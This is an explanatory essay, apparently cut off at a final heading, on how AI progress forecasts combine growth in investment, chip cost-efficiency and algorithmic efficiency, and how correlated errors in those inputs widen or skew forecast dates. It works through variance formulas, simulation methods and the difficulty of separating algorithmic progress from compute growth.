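# How Interacting Growth Inputs Shape the Errors of AI Progress Forecasts

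## What AI progress forecasts are built from and how they go wrong

An AI progress forecast estimates how capable artificial intelligence will be at a future date, or when it will reach a given level, such as doing most economically valuable work as well as people do. In many of the best-known forecasts, the forecaster estimates how fast developers are raising their spending, how fast chips are getting cheaper and how fast training methods are improving, multiplies these rates together, and works out when the product will be large enough for the level in question. But these inputs affect one another. Developers spend money on chips and on the researchers who improve the methods, and better results bring in more money. How wrong can a forecast be, and in which direction, when its inputs depend on one another in this way?

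### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 in all. This growth comes from increased investment, better chip performance per dollar and longer training runs.

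Investment is the money that developers put into chips, data centres and training. According to the same dashboard, the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Chip performance per dollar is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and it has grown by an average factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as a new generation of chips took over most of the spending. A forecaster who measured the trend in mid-2024 would have found a much lower rate.

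Epoch AI found that the length of training runs, meaning the time a developer spends training one model, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects this growth to stop. A run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve, so a forecaster who misjudges those rates will probably misjudge the limit too. Developers could also respond to the limit by adding chips faster, in which case errors in forecasting run length and investment would partly cancel out.

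Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute yields, and its growth is called algorithmic progress. Researchers measure it by tracking how much compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of capability. If the requirement falls to a third within a year, efficiency has tripled. Algorithmic progress is by far the hardest input to measure, because developers often keep their training compute secret and few capability tests last long enough to show a trend. An essay in a newsletter from Epoch AI collects the published estimates and finds error bars spanning growth of about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

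Data, the last input, is the text, images and other material on which a model trains. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5 times a year. Forecasts seldom treat data as a separate factor because the other inputs already include its effects. Training on more data takes more operations, so training compute already includes the effect of data quantity. Better data lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so algorithmic efficiency includes the effect of data quality. According to the Epoch AI essay, data quality may account for most of algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the other factors by 2.5 for dataset growth would therefore count data twice.

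### How the inputs multiply

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year. It expresses better methods as if they were extra hardware. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander sets out the chain with growth rates that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI a year earlier:

spending × FLOP per dollar × run length = training compute, growing 3.6 times a year

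training compute × algorithmic efficiency = 3.6 × 3.0, or about 10.7 times a year before rounding

A developer can therefore train a model with nearly eleven times as much effective compute as a year earlier. Orders of magnitude (factors of ten) are often easier to work with, because rates that multiply can then be added. Adding 0.56 for compute and 0.48 for algorithms gives a little over one order of magnitude a year. At that pace, effective compute grows by a factor of about 140,000 in five years.

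Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same total by a different split in *From AGI to ASI*. They multiply growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that the uncertainty in the factors also compounds. The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring because both use 3 for algorithms. With Epoch AI's dashboard figure of 5 for compute and its essayist's guess of 10 for algorithms, the product is 50.

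Even for training compute alone, the published growth rates of the components do not multiply to the growth rate of the total. Epoch AI estimates that chip speed grows 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and training time 1.53 times. The product is about 3.65, but the trend fitted directly to training compute is 4.17 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because it does not know all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, the product grows 4.27 times a year. The difference between that rate and the directly fitted one is not statistically significant. A forecaster who multiplied the three published medians and extrapolated for ten years would still get a figure almost four times lower than the directly fitted trend gives.

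Forecasters can also count the length of a training run twice, or leave it out, depending on how they define investment. Longer runs cost more, so measuring investment as the cost of a training run already accounts for length. If investment means spending on hardware, run length has to be included as a separate factor.

### Three families of forecast

An input-decomposition model projects each input separately, combines them, and reads off when a required level is reached. Epoch AI published a compact example in 2023. Its target was transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution if people deployed it widely. The model has one central condition:

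*A* × *I* × *F* > *T*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to the starting year, *I* is investment in the largest training run, *F* is FLOP per dollar, and *T* is the effective compute that the target requires. In each of many runs, a computer draws a growth rate for each input from a range, projects the inputs forward, and records the year when the left side passes *T*. Spending cannot exceed a small share of world output, and algorithmic gains level off at a ceiling. The probability of reaching the target by a given year is the share of runs that have passed *T* by then, which is 57% for 2030 and 85% for 2050.

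Such a model assumes that past growth rates will continue up to their ceilings, that capability follows effective compute, and that *T* is roughly right. Epoch AI derived *T* by estimating how much compute a model would need before expert judges could hardly tell its scientific writing from a human's, and it took several of the ranges from polls of its own staff. Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model, instead used estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Some later models also let AI speed up AI research, so growth rates change over the forecast.

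Trend extrapolation fits a line to past measurements of AI capability and extends it, without modeling the causes of progress. The forecaster does not have to estimate how much compute and algorithms each contributed, which removes one source of error. But the method assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue to produce it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that it cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus. For example, a limit on the length of training runs would not show in the trend until after it had begun to constrain them.

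In expert surveys, AI researchers or practised forecasters give dates and probabilities. This category also includes forecasting platforms and prediction markets, which pool the judgements of many participants. Whoever runs the survey assumes that respondents weigh the evidence sensibly and that they all understand the question the same way. The second assumption is doubtful. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, a similar-sounding question, was 69 years later, in 2116.

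These families overlap in practice. An input-decomposition model relies partly on extrapolating each input, and experts have usually seen both the models and the trend lines.

### The yardsticks

A forecast also needs a measure of capability, and the choice of measure affects what counts as an error. The most familiar measure is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves. Scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve, which left little room to measure further progress. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years, so a ten-year forecast of a single score will extend past the point where that score can track progress.

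The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get round this by placing models on a single scale based on their results on many benchmarks. Analysts can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test at a useful level of difficulty. An ECI value is abstract, but Epoch AI publishes an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that converts it into an expected score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without such reasoning advanced 6 points a year.

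The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the model on over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The result measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours, which only the most capable models reach, are unreliable with its present tasks.

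Pretraining loss is how badly a base model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Of these measures it has the closest tie to the inputs. The scaling law in Epoch AI's 2023 model has the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* the amount of training data, and *E* a floor that no increase in either can remove. (This *A* is a fitted constant, unrelated to the *A* for algorithmic efficiency above.) A forecaster who knows *N* and *D* can predict the loss quite well. What a given loss means for useful work is much less clear.

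### The structure of errors

Error structure covers five properties of a forecast's errors: bias, spread, skew, growth with distance into the future, and correlation. Checking only whether the forecast was right misses most of what we can learn from its errors.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Biological Anchors and a successor model assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7, so both were biased toward late dates. Spread is how widely the errors scatter, as in the range from 2 to 50 times a year for algorithmic progress. Skew means that errors on one side can be much larger than on the other. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the median date was 2029, while the 10% date was 2025, four years earlier, and the 90% date was 2084, 55 years later.

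Errors also grow with the length of the forecast. Projections from Epoch AI's two figures for the growth of training compute, 4.17 and 5 times a year, differ by a factor of 1.2 after one year and by about 6 after ten.

The direction of a forecast's error depends largely on whether the errors in its inputs are correlated, meaning that they tend to move together. Someone who fails to foresee an investment boom will underestimate both compute and algorithmic progress, since the boom pays for both, and the errors add up. Errors can instead cancel when an analyst divides past progress between the two inputs. Crediting too much to compute leaves too little for algorithms, but the forecast goes wrong only if one input slows and the other keeps growing at its old rate.

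### Scoring a forecast

The most natural score for a forecast is its error in years, the forecast date minus the actual date. When the forecast is of a quantity at a fixed date, such as the training compute of the largest model in 2030, analysts more often measure the error in orders of magnitude, so that forecasts ten times too high and ten times too low count equally. Analysts can convert one kind of error into the other using the growth rate. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, a tenfold mistake about the required level shifts the forecast date by about one year, compared with nearly two years if it grows 3.6 times a year.

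Forecasts that give ranges can be tested in a third way, by checking how often the outcome falls inside them. About eight in ten outcomes should fall within 80% ranges. If fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident. Biological Anchors used single values for algorithmic progress and for the fall in compute prices, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made its range too narrow. A very wide range, such as 2 to 50, will seldom miss but is of little use to a planner.

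Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, so nobody has a track record on the question. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Analysts therefore score forecasts of nearer quantities, such as input growth or benchmark results, or run a backtest, in which they fit a method to data up to a past date and compare its output with what followed. Correlation limits these tests too. Ten forecasts of ten benchmarks for the same year all depend on the same investment and the same new methods, so if all ten are too low, the result is closer to one error than to ten independent errors.

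## How uncertain growth rates combine into an uncertain date

An input-decomposition model calculates a date from how much more effective compute the target requires and how fast effective compute is growing. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which extends Biological Anchors, divides the first by the second to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute. If the effective compute of the largest training run grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the transition takes 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. Both figures are rough, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible for the compute requirement alone.

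### Adding growth rates and their errors

Effective compute *E* is a product of investment *I*, FLOP per dollar *F* and algorithmic efficiency *A*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *E* = log *I* + log *F* + log *A*

With logarithms to base 10, every term is in orders of magnitude. The growth rate of each input is the yearly change in its term, so the growth rates add up as well. If *i*, *h* and *a* are the growth rates of investment, hardware and algorithms, total growth is

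*g* = *i* + *h* + *a*

Investment here means the cost of a training run, so it already includes the run's length.

The formula for the variance of a sum gives the spread of the total. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

Var(*g*) = Var(*i*) + Var(*h*) + Var(*a*) + 2Cov(*i*, *h*) + 2Cov(*i*, *a*) + 2Cov(*h*, *a*)

The covariance of two errors is their correlation, a number between −1 and +1, multiplied by both standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated, their covariance is zero. Two unrelated errors that each have a standard deviation of 0.2 have a combined standard deviation of 0.28, not 0.4, because one often offsets part of the other. With a correlation of +1 the combined standard deviation is 0.4, and with −1 the errors cancel completely.

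How fast a forecast's error grows also depends on whether the error persists from year to year. A forecast that underestimates a growth rate by 0.25 orders of magnitude every year is 2.5 orders of magnitude too low after ten years, a factor of about 300. Independent yearly shocks, such as an unusually good or bad year for investment, accumulate more slowly. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of years. Ten yearly shocks, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 orders of magnitude, have a combined standard deviation of 0.79, a factor of about 6. For distant dates, getting the average rate right therefore matters much more than predicting which years will be good. Epoch AI's 2023 model draws each growth rate once per run and keeps it until the input nears its ceiling, so it treats all uncertainty about growth as persistent.

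### From growth to a date

If *D* is the gap in orders of magnitude and growth is steady, the time to arrival is

*t* = *D* / *g*

Because *g* is in the denominator, equal errors in growth produce unequal errors in years. With a gap of 6 and growth of 1.01 a year, the target arrives in 5.9 years. It arrives 1.4 years earlier if growth is 0.3 higher, but 2.5 years later if growth is 0.3 lower, and the delay has no limit as growth approaches zero. Forecasters who are equally unsure in both directions about growth should therefore expect a long tail of late dates. The average date is a poor summary of such a distribution because a few very slow runs can move it a long way, while medians and percentiles are more stable.

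Davidson's simulation has a tail of this kind. Across 10,000 runs, the 10th-percentile date for AI that can automate all cognitive tasks is 2029.6, the median is 2043.3, and the 90th-percentile date is 2100 or later. The project's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives a mean of 2051.5, about eight years after the median. The tail comes partly from dividing by an uncertain growth rate, but also from a very uncertain compute requirement and the limit on how far spending can grow.

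Ceilings contribute to the late tail in Epoch AI's 2023 model too. The model replaces an input's projected value *v* with *l*(1 − e^(−*v*/*l*)), where *l* is the ceiling. The result is close to *v* when *v* is much smaller than *l*, and it never exceeds *l*. If spending and algorithms both approach their ceilings before effective compute reaches the requirement, further growth can come only from cheaper computing and the slow growth of the world economy, so reaching the requirement may take decades.

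### A worked example

Suppose the gap is 6 orders of magnitude. Each year, investment grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude, hardware by 0.13 and algorithms by 0.48, or by factors of about 2.5, 1.35 and 3. The standard deviations of these growth rates are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.20. All these figures are illustrative, but the growth rates are close to published ones.

Total growth is 0.40 + 0.13 + 0.48 = 1.01, so the median time to arrival is 6 / 1.01 = 5.9 years. If the errors are independent, the variance is

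0.15² + 0.04² + 0.20² = 0.0225 + 0.0016 + 0.0400 = 0.0641

and the standard deviation is 0.253. In a normal distribution, the middle 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so growth lies between 0.6855 and 1.3345. Dividing 6 by these limits gives a range of 4.5 to 8.8 years.

If the errors in investment and algorithms have a correlation of +0.6, the extra term is 2 × 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.036, which raises the variance from 0.0641 to 0.1001. A correlation of −0.6 lowers it from 0.0641 to 0.0281.

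| Correlation between investment and algorithms | Standard deviation of growth | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.168 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.253 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 5% |
| +0.6 | 0.316 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 10% |

The median is the same in every row, so a forecaster who reports only a median date can ignore correlation without changing the result. The range is more than twice as wide in the last row as in the first, mostly because it extends later. Compared with independence, a correlation of +0.6 doubles the chance of waiting more than ten years but raises the chance of arrival within five years only from 23% to 27%.

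The example treats the gap as known, which no real forecaster can do. For moderate errors that are independent of each other, the relative variances of the gap and the growth rate roughly add:

(SD(*t*) / *t*)² ≈ (SD(*D*) / *D*)² + (SD(*g*) / *g*)²

If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of growth is about 25% of its mean. The gap is 6 orders of magnitude, so an uncertainty of 1.5 orders of magnitude in the gap is also 25%, and would affect the date about as much as all the uncertainty about growth.

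### Why the errors move together

Mistakes about the past, future shocks, and causal links between inputs all produce correlated errors. A single correlation figure does not distinguish these sources, even though the correlations they produce have different signs and need different treatment.

Mistakes in estimating past growth rates tend to be negatively correlated, because any growth an analyst wrongly credits to compute is left out of the estimate for algorithms. In the worked example, suppose that investment really grew by 0.55 a year and algorithms by 0.33, instead of the analyst's estimates of 0.40 and 0.48. Total growth is still 1.01, so the forecast date is right as long as both trends continue. If investment growth then halves, the analyst expects total growth of 0.81 and arrival in 7.4 years, while the true rates give 0.735 and 8.2 years.

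Shocks that hit several inputs at once usually make their growth rates positively correlated. A financial crisis, for example, would reduce both chip purchases and research budgets. Davidson expects this pattern across the whole industry, and thinks that if spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably will too. Even perfect measurement of past growth rates would not remove the uncertainty from future shocks.

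Growth in one input can also affect growth in another, and this effect is usually positive as well. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research leads to about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research leads to about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. An error of one percentage point in the growth of cumulative hardware research spending therefore becomes an error of about five points in the growth of FLOP per dollar. Some effects are negative. For example, faster progress in chips and methods shortens the longest training run that makes economic sense.

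A causal link can move the central date as well as the range. Adding a correlation to the worked example left the median at 5.9 years, but if extra investment also speeds up algorithmic progress, a forecaster who expects investment to accelerate has to raise both growth rates. The effect may also be delayed, which a correlation between two constant growth rates cannot represent. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual spending on hardware research suddenly rose from 5% to 17% a year, growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to pass 10%.

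Forecasters can go wrong by measuring one kind of dependence and applying it to another. For example, published estimates of past compute growth and algorithmic progress might be negatively correlated only because analysts divided the same total between the two. Applying that correlation to future shocks would make the range of forecast dates too narrow. It is safer to include separate terms in the model for errors in the estimated past rates and for later departures from those rates.

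### How simulations represent dependence

The simplest approach is to sample each input independently. Epoch AI's 2023 model does this for investment, algorithms and hardware. It includes no correlation between their growth rates, so a run with very fast investment growth is no more likely than any other to have fast algorithmic progress. The resulting range is too narrow if shared shocks dominate, and too wide if most of the uncertainty is about how to divide past progress between the inputs.

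Thomas Kwa also uses independent draws in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model on which Kwa based it. Kwa draws the combined returns to research labour and compute, as well as labour's share of that total, then calculates the separate returns from these two values. A larger share for labour leaves less for compute, so the separate returns are correlated even though Kwa did not specify a correlation.

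Rank correlation lets the modeller set the dependence between inputs directly. The computer draws values from each input's distribution but pairs them so that high values of one tend to occur with high values of another. Only the order of the values matters, so the method works for skewed distributions and leaves the range of each input unchanged. Davidson's simulation uses this method. According to the instructions for its code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users can change the rank correlations in a spreadsheet tab.

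Davidson assumed a strong correlation between investment growth rates in different areas of AI, and a medium correlation between investment growth and the compute required for full automation. If the requirement is low, spending starts from a lower base and can grow faster. Low requirements therefore tend to coincide with fast growth and high requirements with slow growth, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

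Another medium correlation is between the compute requirement and the distance from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. A higher requirement delays full automation. But for a given requirement, a longer distance brings full automation forward, because partly capable AI arrives sooner and can help with research. When both are large, their effects on the date partly cancel. A positive correlation widens the range of dates only when both inputs push the date in the same direction.

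Davidson later judged that the correlations were too strong and were "extremizing the tail outcomes". The sampling makes the tails less extreme, because every draw falls between a conservative and an aggressive value. The code's instructions describe these values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would allow more extreme draws. It is hard to tell from the published results how much the correlations and the limited sampling range offset each other.

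Davidson's simulation also checks whether each draw implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. If it does, the simulation keeps the compute requirement and redraws the other parameters until they no longer imply this. A low requirement can then occur only with a fairly small distance between partial and full automation, which makes the two more dependent on each other. Redrawing also lowers the median distance from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

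*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when AI will outperform the best human programmers by adding up the months needed to overcome a series of obstacles, such as working in large codebases and working without outside feedback. It samples these times with a positive correlation because an AI that finds one obstacle hard will probably find the others hard too. The variance formula applies directly to the months here, and the correlation widens the range for the total.

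A modeller can instead write the causal link into the equations. In Davidson's model, research spending determines how fast software and hardware improve, and the rank correlations cover only the parameters that remain uncertain. Epoch AI does the same in GATE, a model of AI and the economy in which investment pays for the compute that makes AI systems more capable. Kwa's model also links its inputs, despite the independent draws, because software progress depends on labour and compute. Epoch AI notes that models which only extrapolate can produce wider ranges than models with explicit causes, and can overstate the chance of very late dates. But a causal model's accuracy depends on its estimate of how strongly one input affects another, and that estimate also needs a distribution.

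### What fixed values leave out

A fixed growth rate has zero variance and zero covariance with the other inputs, so its variance and covariance terms drop out of the formula. Fixing algorithmic growth at 0.48 in the worked example reduces the variance from 0.0641 to 0.0241. The 80% range shrinks from 4.5–8.8 years to 5.0–7.4 years, although the forecaster has learned nothing. If the original uncertainties were right and independent, the true date would fall inside the narrower range about 57% of the time. If investment and algorithmic growth instead had a correlation of +0.6, the figure would be 47%.

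Marius Hobbhahn, for example, criticized Biological Anchors as overconfident because it used single values. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* recounts that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. The model assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 30% a year, but the actual growth was about 200%. The difference is 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, roughly three quarters of the total shortfall in growth. The other errors were smaller but also underestimated growth, so they did not offset this one.

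Scott Alexander suggests that using distributions might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis to identify algorithmic progress as crucial. That is plausible, but a distribution based on the evidence Ajeya Cotra cited would probably still have been too narrow. In those studies, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months, so algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.9 a year. A factor of 3 is well above that range. To include it, Cotra would have had to allow for faster progress on the most advanced models than on the older, easier tasks in the studies.

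Replacing fixed values with distributions can also shift the median in a model more complicated than a single division. Lifland did this in May 2025 for two inputs, the share of progress that comes from software and how quickly the time horizon's doubling time shrinks. The new median dates were one to three months later than the old ones. Lifland warns that these estimates are not precise to within a month or two, so any effect on the median was small.

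Forecasting models still often use fixed values for some growth rates. In Kwa's model, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and the number of human researchers doubles each year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. These paths are the same in every run, so the range of dates assumes that compute and staff grow as expected and leaves out uncertainty about future chip supply and hiring.

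### Finding the input that matters most

A variance breakdown shows how much of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from each input. For an input *x*, the share is

*S* = Var(E[*g* | *x*]) / Var(*g*)

where E[*g* | *x*] is the growth one would expect after learning the true value of *x*. The share is the part of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that value. It is best to apply the formula to growth and not to the date, because runs with growth near zero would dominate the variance of the date.

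With independent inputs, algorithms account for 0.0400 / 0.0641, or 62%, of the variance in the worked example. Investment accounts for 35% and hardware for 2.5%. Research that halved the standard deviation for algorithms would narrow the range to 4.8–7.8 years, while the same improvement for hardware would hardly change it. The example also understates the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. An 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year, the guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, implies a standard deviation of about 0.55, which would raise algorithms' share of the variance to more than 90%.

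Correlation changes these shares. At a correlation of +0.6, learning the true rate for algorithms would remove 84% of the variance, and learning the rate for investment would remove 73%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each rate is also evidence about the other. At −0.6, the shares are 43% and 3%. Learning that investment is growing faster than expected then barely changes the estimate of total growth, because algorithms are probably improving more slowly than expected by nearly the same amount.

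Most published analyses use simpler methods. Davidson moves each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and finds that the compute requirement matters most for the speed of takeoff, followed by the distance between partial and full automation. This gives a useful ranking, but it ignores correlations and how likely the extreme values are. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Likewise, Kwa observes that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, but how much this adds to the overall uncertainty depends on the probability given to each value.

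Kwa's own sensitivity analysis comes closer to a variance breakdown. Kwa varies one parameter while drawing the others from their distributions, and plots the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. The two parameters that matter most by far are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a larger share of the work. If only one of them is high, the median generally stays before 2036, and Kwa concludes that later dates require both to be high. The chance of later dates therefore depends heavily on whether the two tend to be high together, but the model draws them independently.

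## Why the contribution of algorithms is hard to separate from that of compute

A developer can count its chips and the hours they ran, but it cannot directly measure how efficient its algorithms are. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the improvement in AI models the growth of compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error in the estimate for compute therefore causes an error in the estimate for algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain.

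### The residual method

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate on which much later work builds. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the loss on standard collections of text. They then took the usual scaling law for loss and let both of its terms shrink over time:

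*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α) · e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^β) · e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the publication date and *Y*₀ is a reference year. *N*, *D* and *E* are model size, training data and the floor, as before. The new constants *a* and *b* describe how fast the two terms shrink when *N* and *D* stay the same. Ho and colleagues attribute all of this shrinkage to algorithms.

To express it as a saving in compute, they divide each constant by the matching exponent. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the rates for size and data add up:

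algorithmic progress = *a*/α + *b*/β

halving time = ln 2 / (*a*/α + *b*/β)

The exponents α and β measure how much a larger model or dataset helps. They are in the denominator of the estimate of algorithmic progress, so an analyst who underestimates the benefit of scale will overestimate algorithmic progress.

After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this range. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while training compute grew about a millionfold. But the conference version of their paper, published later in 2024, has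 a much wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or roughly 1.5 to 64 times a year.

### One trend with two explanations

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of larger training runs and better methods are hard to separate because the two arrived together, a problem statisticians call collinearity. If every model used exactly four times as much compute as the best model a year earlier, no amount of data could show whether compute or the passage of time had improved the models. Only models that depart from the common trend, such as a small model trained late, help separate the two effects.

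In a linear regression with compute (in logarithms) and time as the only predictors, if the two have a correlation of ρ across the models, the errors in their estimated effects have a correlation of −ρ. Each effect's standard error is also 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as it would be if compute and time were uncorrelated, or 3.2 times as large when ρ = 0.95. The combined effect of one more year and a year's growth in compute can still be estimated quite precisely, because the two errors mostly cancel.

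Suppose a capability index has risen by 10 points a year while training compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 4. If each order of magnitude of compute adds 10 points, compute explains 6 of the yearly points and algorithms explain the other 4, which is equivalent to 0.4 orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of 2.5 a year. If each order of magnitude adds only 5 points, compute explains 3 points and algorithms explain 7, which is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25 a year. Both splits fit the past data exactly, and both factors are within the range of published estimates.

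The table shows how soon each analyst expects the index to rise by another 50 points.

| Future growth of training compute (orders of magnitude a year) | Each order of magnitude adds 10 points | Each order of magnitude adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.6 (as before) | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.3 | 7.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 0 | 12.5 years | 7.1 years |

As long as compute keeps growing at the old rate, the analysts have no reason to forecast different dates, and new data will not show which of them is right. But if compute growth stops, their forecasts differ by more than five years.

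The errors cancel only because the target is a level of capability. Many input-decomposition models state the target as an amount of effective compute. The forecaster then adds an estimate of algorithmic progress to a separately measured growth rate for training compute, and nothing offsets an error in that estimate. If the gap is 6 orders of magnitude, the first analyst would expect growth of 1.0 orders of magnitude a year and arrival in 6 years, while the second would expect growth of 2.0 and arrival in 3, even if compute growth never changed. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors underestimated algorithmic progress, which made its forecast dates later.

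One way around collinearity is to compare models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation contains models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, so they could estimate the effect of compute within a generation and then calculate how much of the improvement between models compute did not explain. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year.

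However, the uncertainty remained. Each generation supplied only four models, and the estimated effect of compute ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 capability units for each unit of log compute. The higher value implies 4-fold algorithmic progress a year, and the lower value implies 20-fold. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. By contrast, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate the growth of frontier capability quite precisely, at 0.55 units a year with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

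### Developers with different algorithms

The equation with a time trend also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this cannot be literally true, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on the quality of their algorithms. An analyst who cannot observe that quality will therefore misjudge the effect of scale.

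The direction of the error depends on whether developers with better methods use more or less data. If they use more, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less data because they can lead the market without more, both errors are reversed. Whitfill proves this relationship under fairly mild conditions and considers both patterns plausible.

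To estimate how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and invented values for the quality of each developer's methods. In the simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. At the extremes, the estimates were wrong by up to about a factor of four. These numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

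The real data contain a hint that the bias may be even larger. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small would overstate that rate ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to 6 years. Whitfill presents this only as a preliminary estimate, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

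A correction that large is hard to reconcile with more direct evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. This measurement does not require an estimate of β because it follows a single level of loss over time. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and savings at its level may not carry over to the largest models.

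*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates a separate effect for each company to account for differences between developers. Training compute for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by all developers produced only a 7.5-fold gain. Company-specific advantages were also far too small to make up the difference, so compute explains most of the advance at the frontier. Better techniques contributed much more to small, efficient models. The best estimate of how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms may therefore depend on which models a forecaster wants to predict.

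### Innovations that pay off at scale

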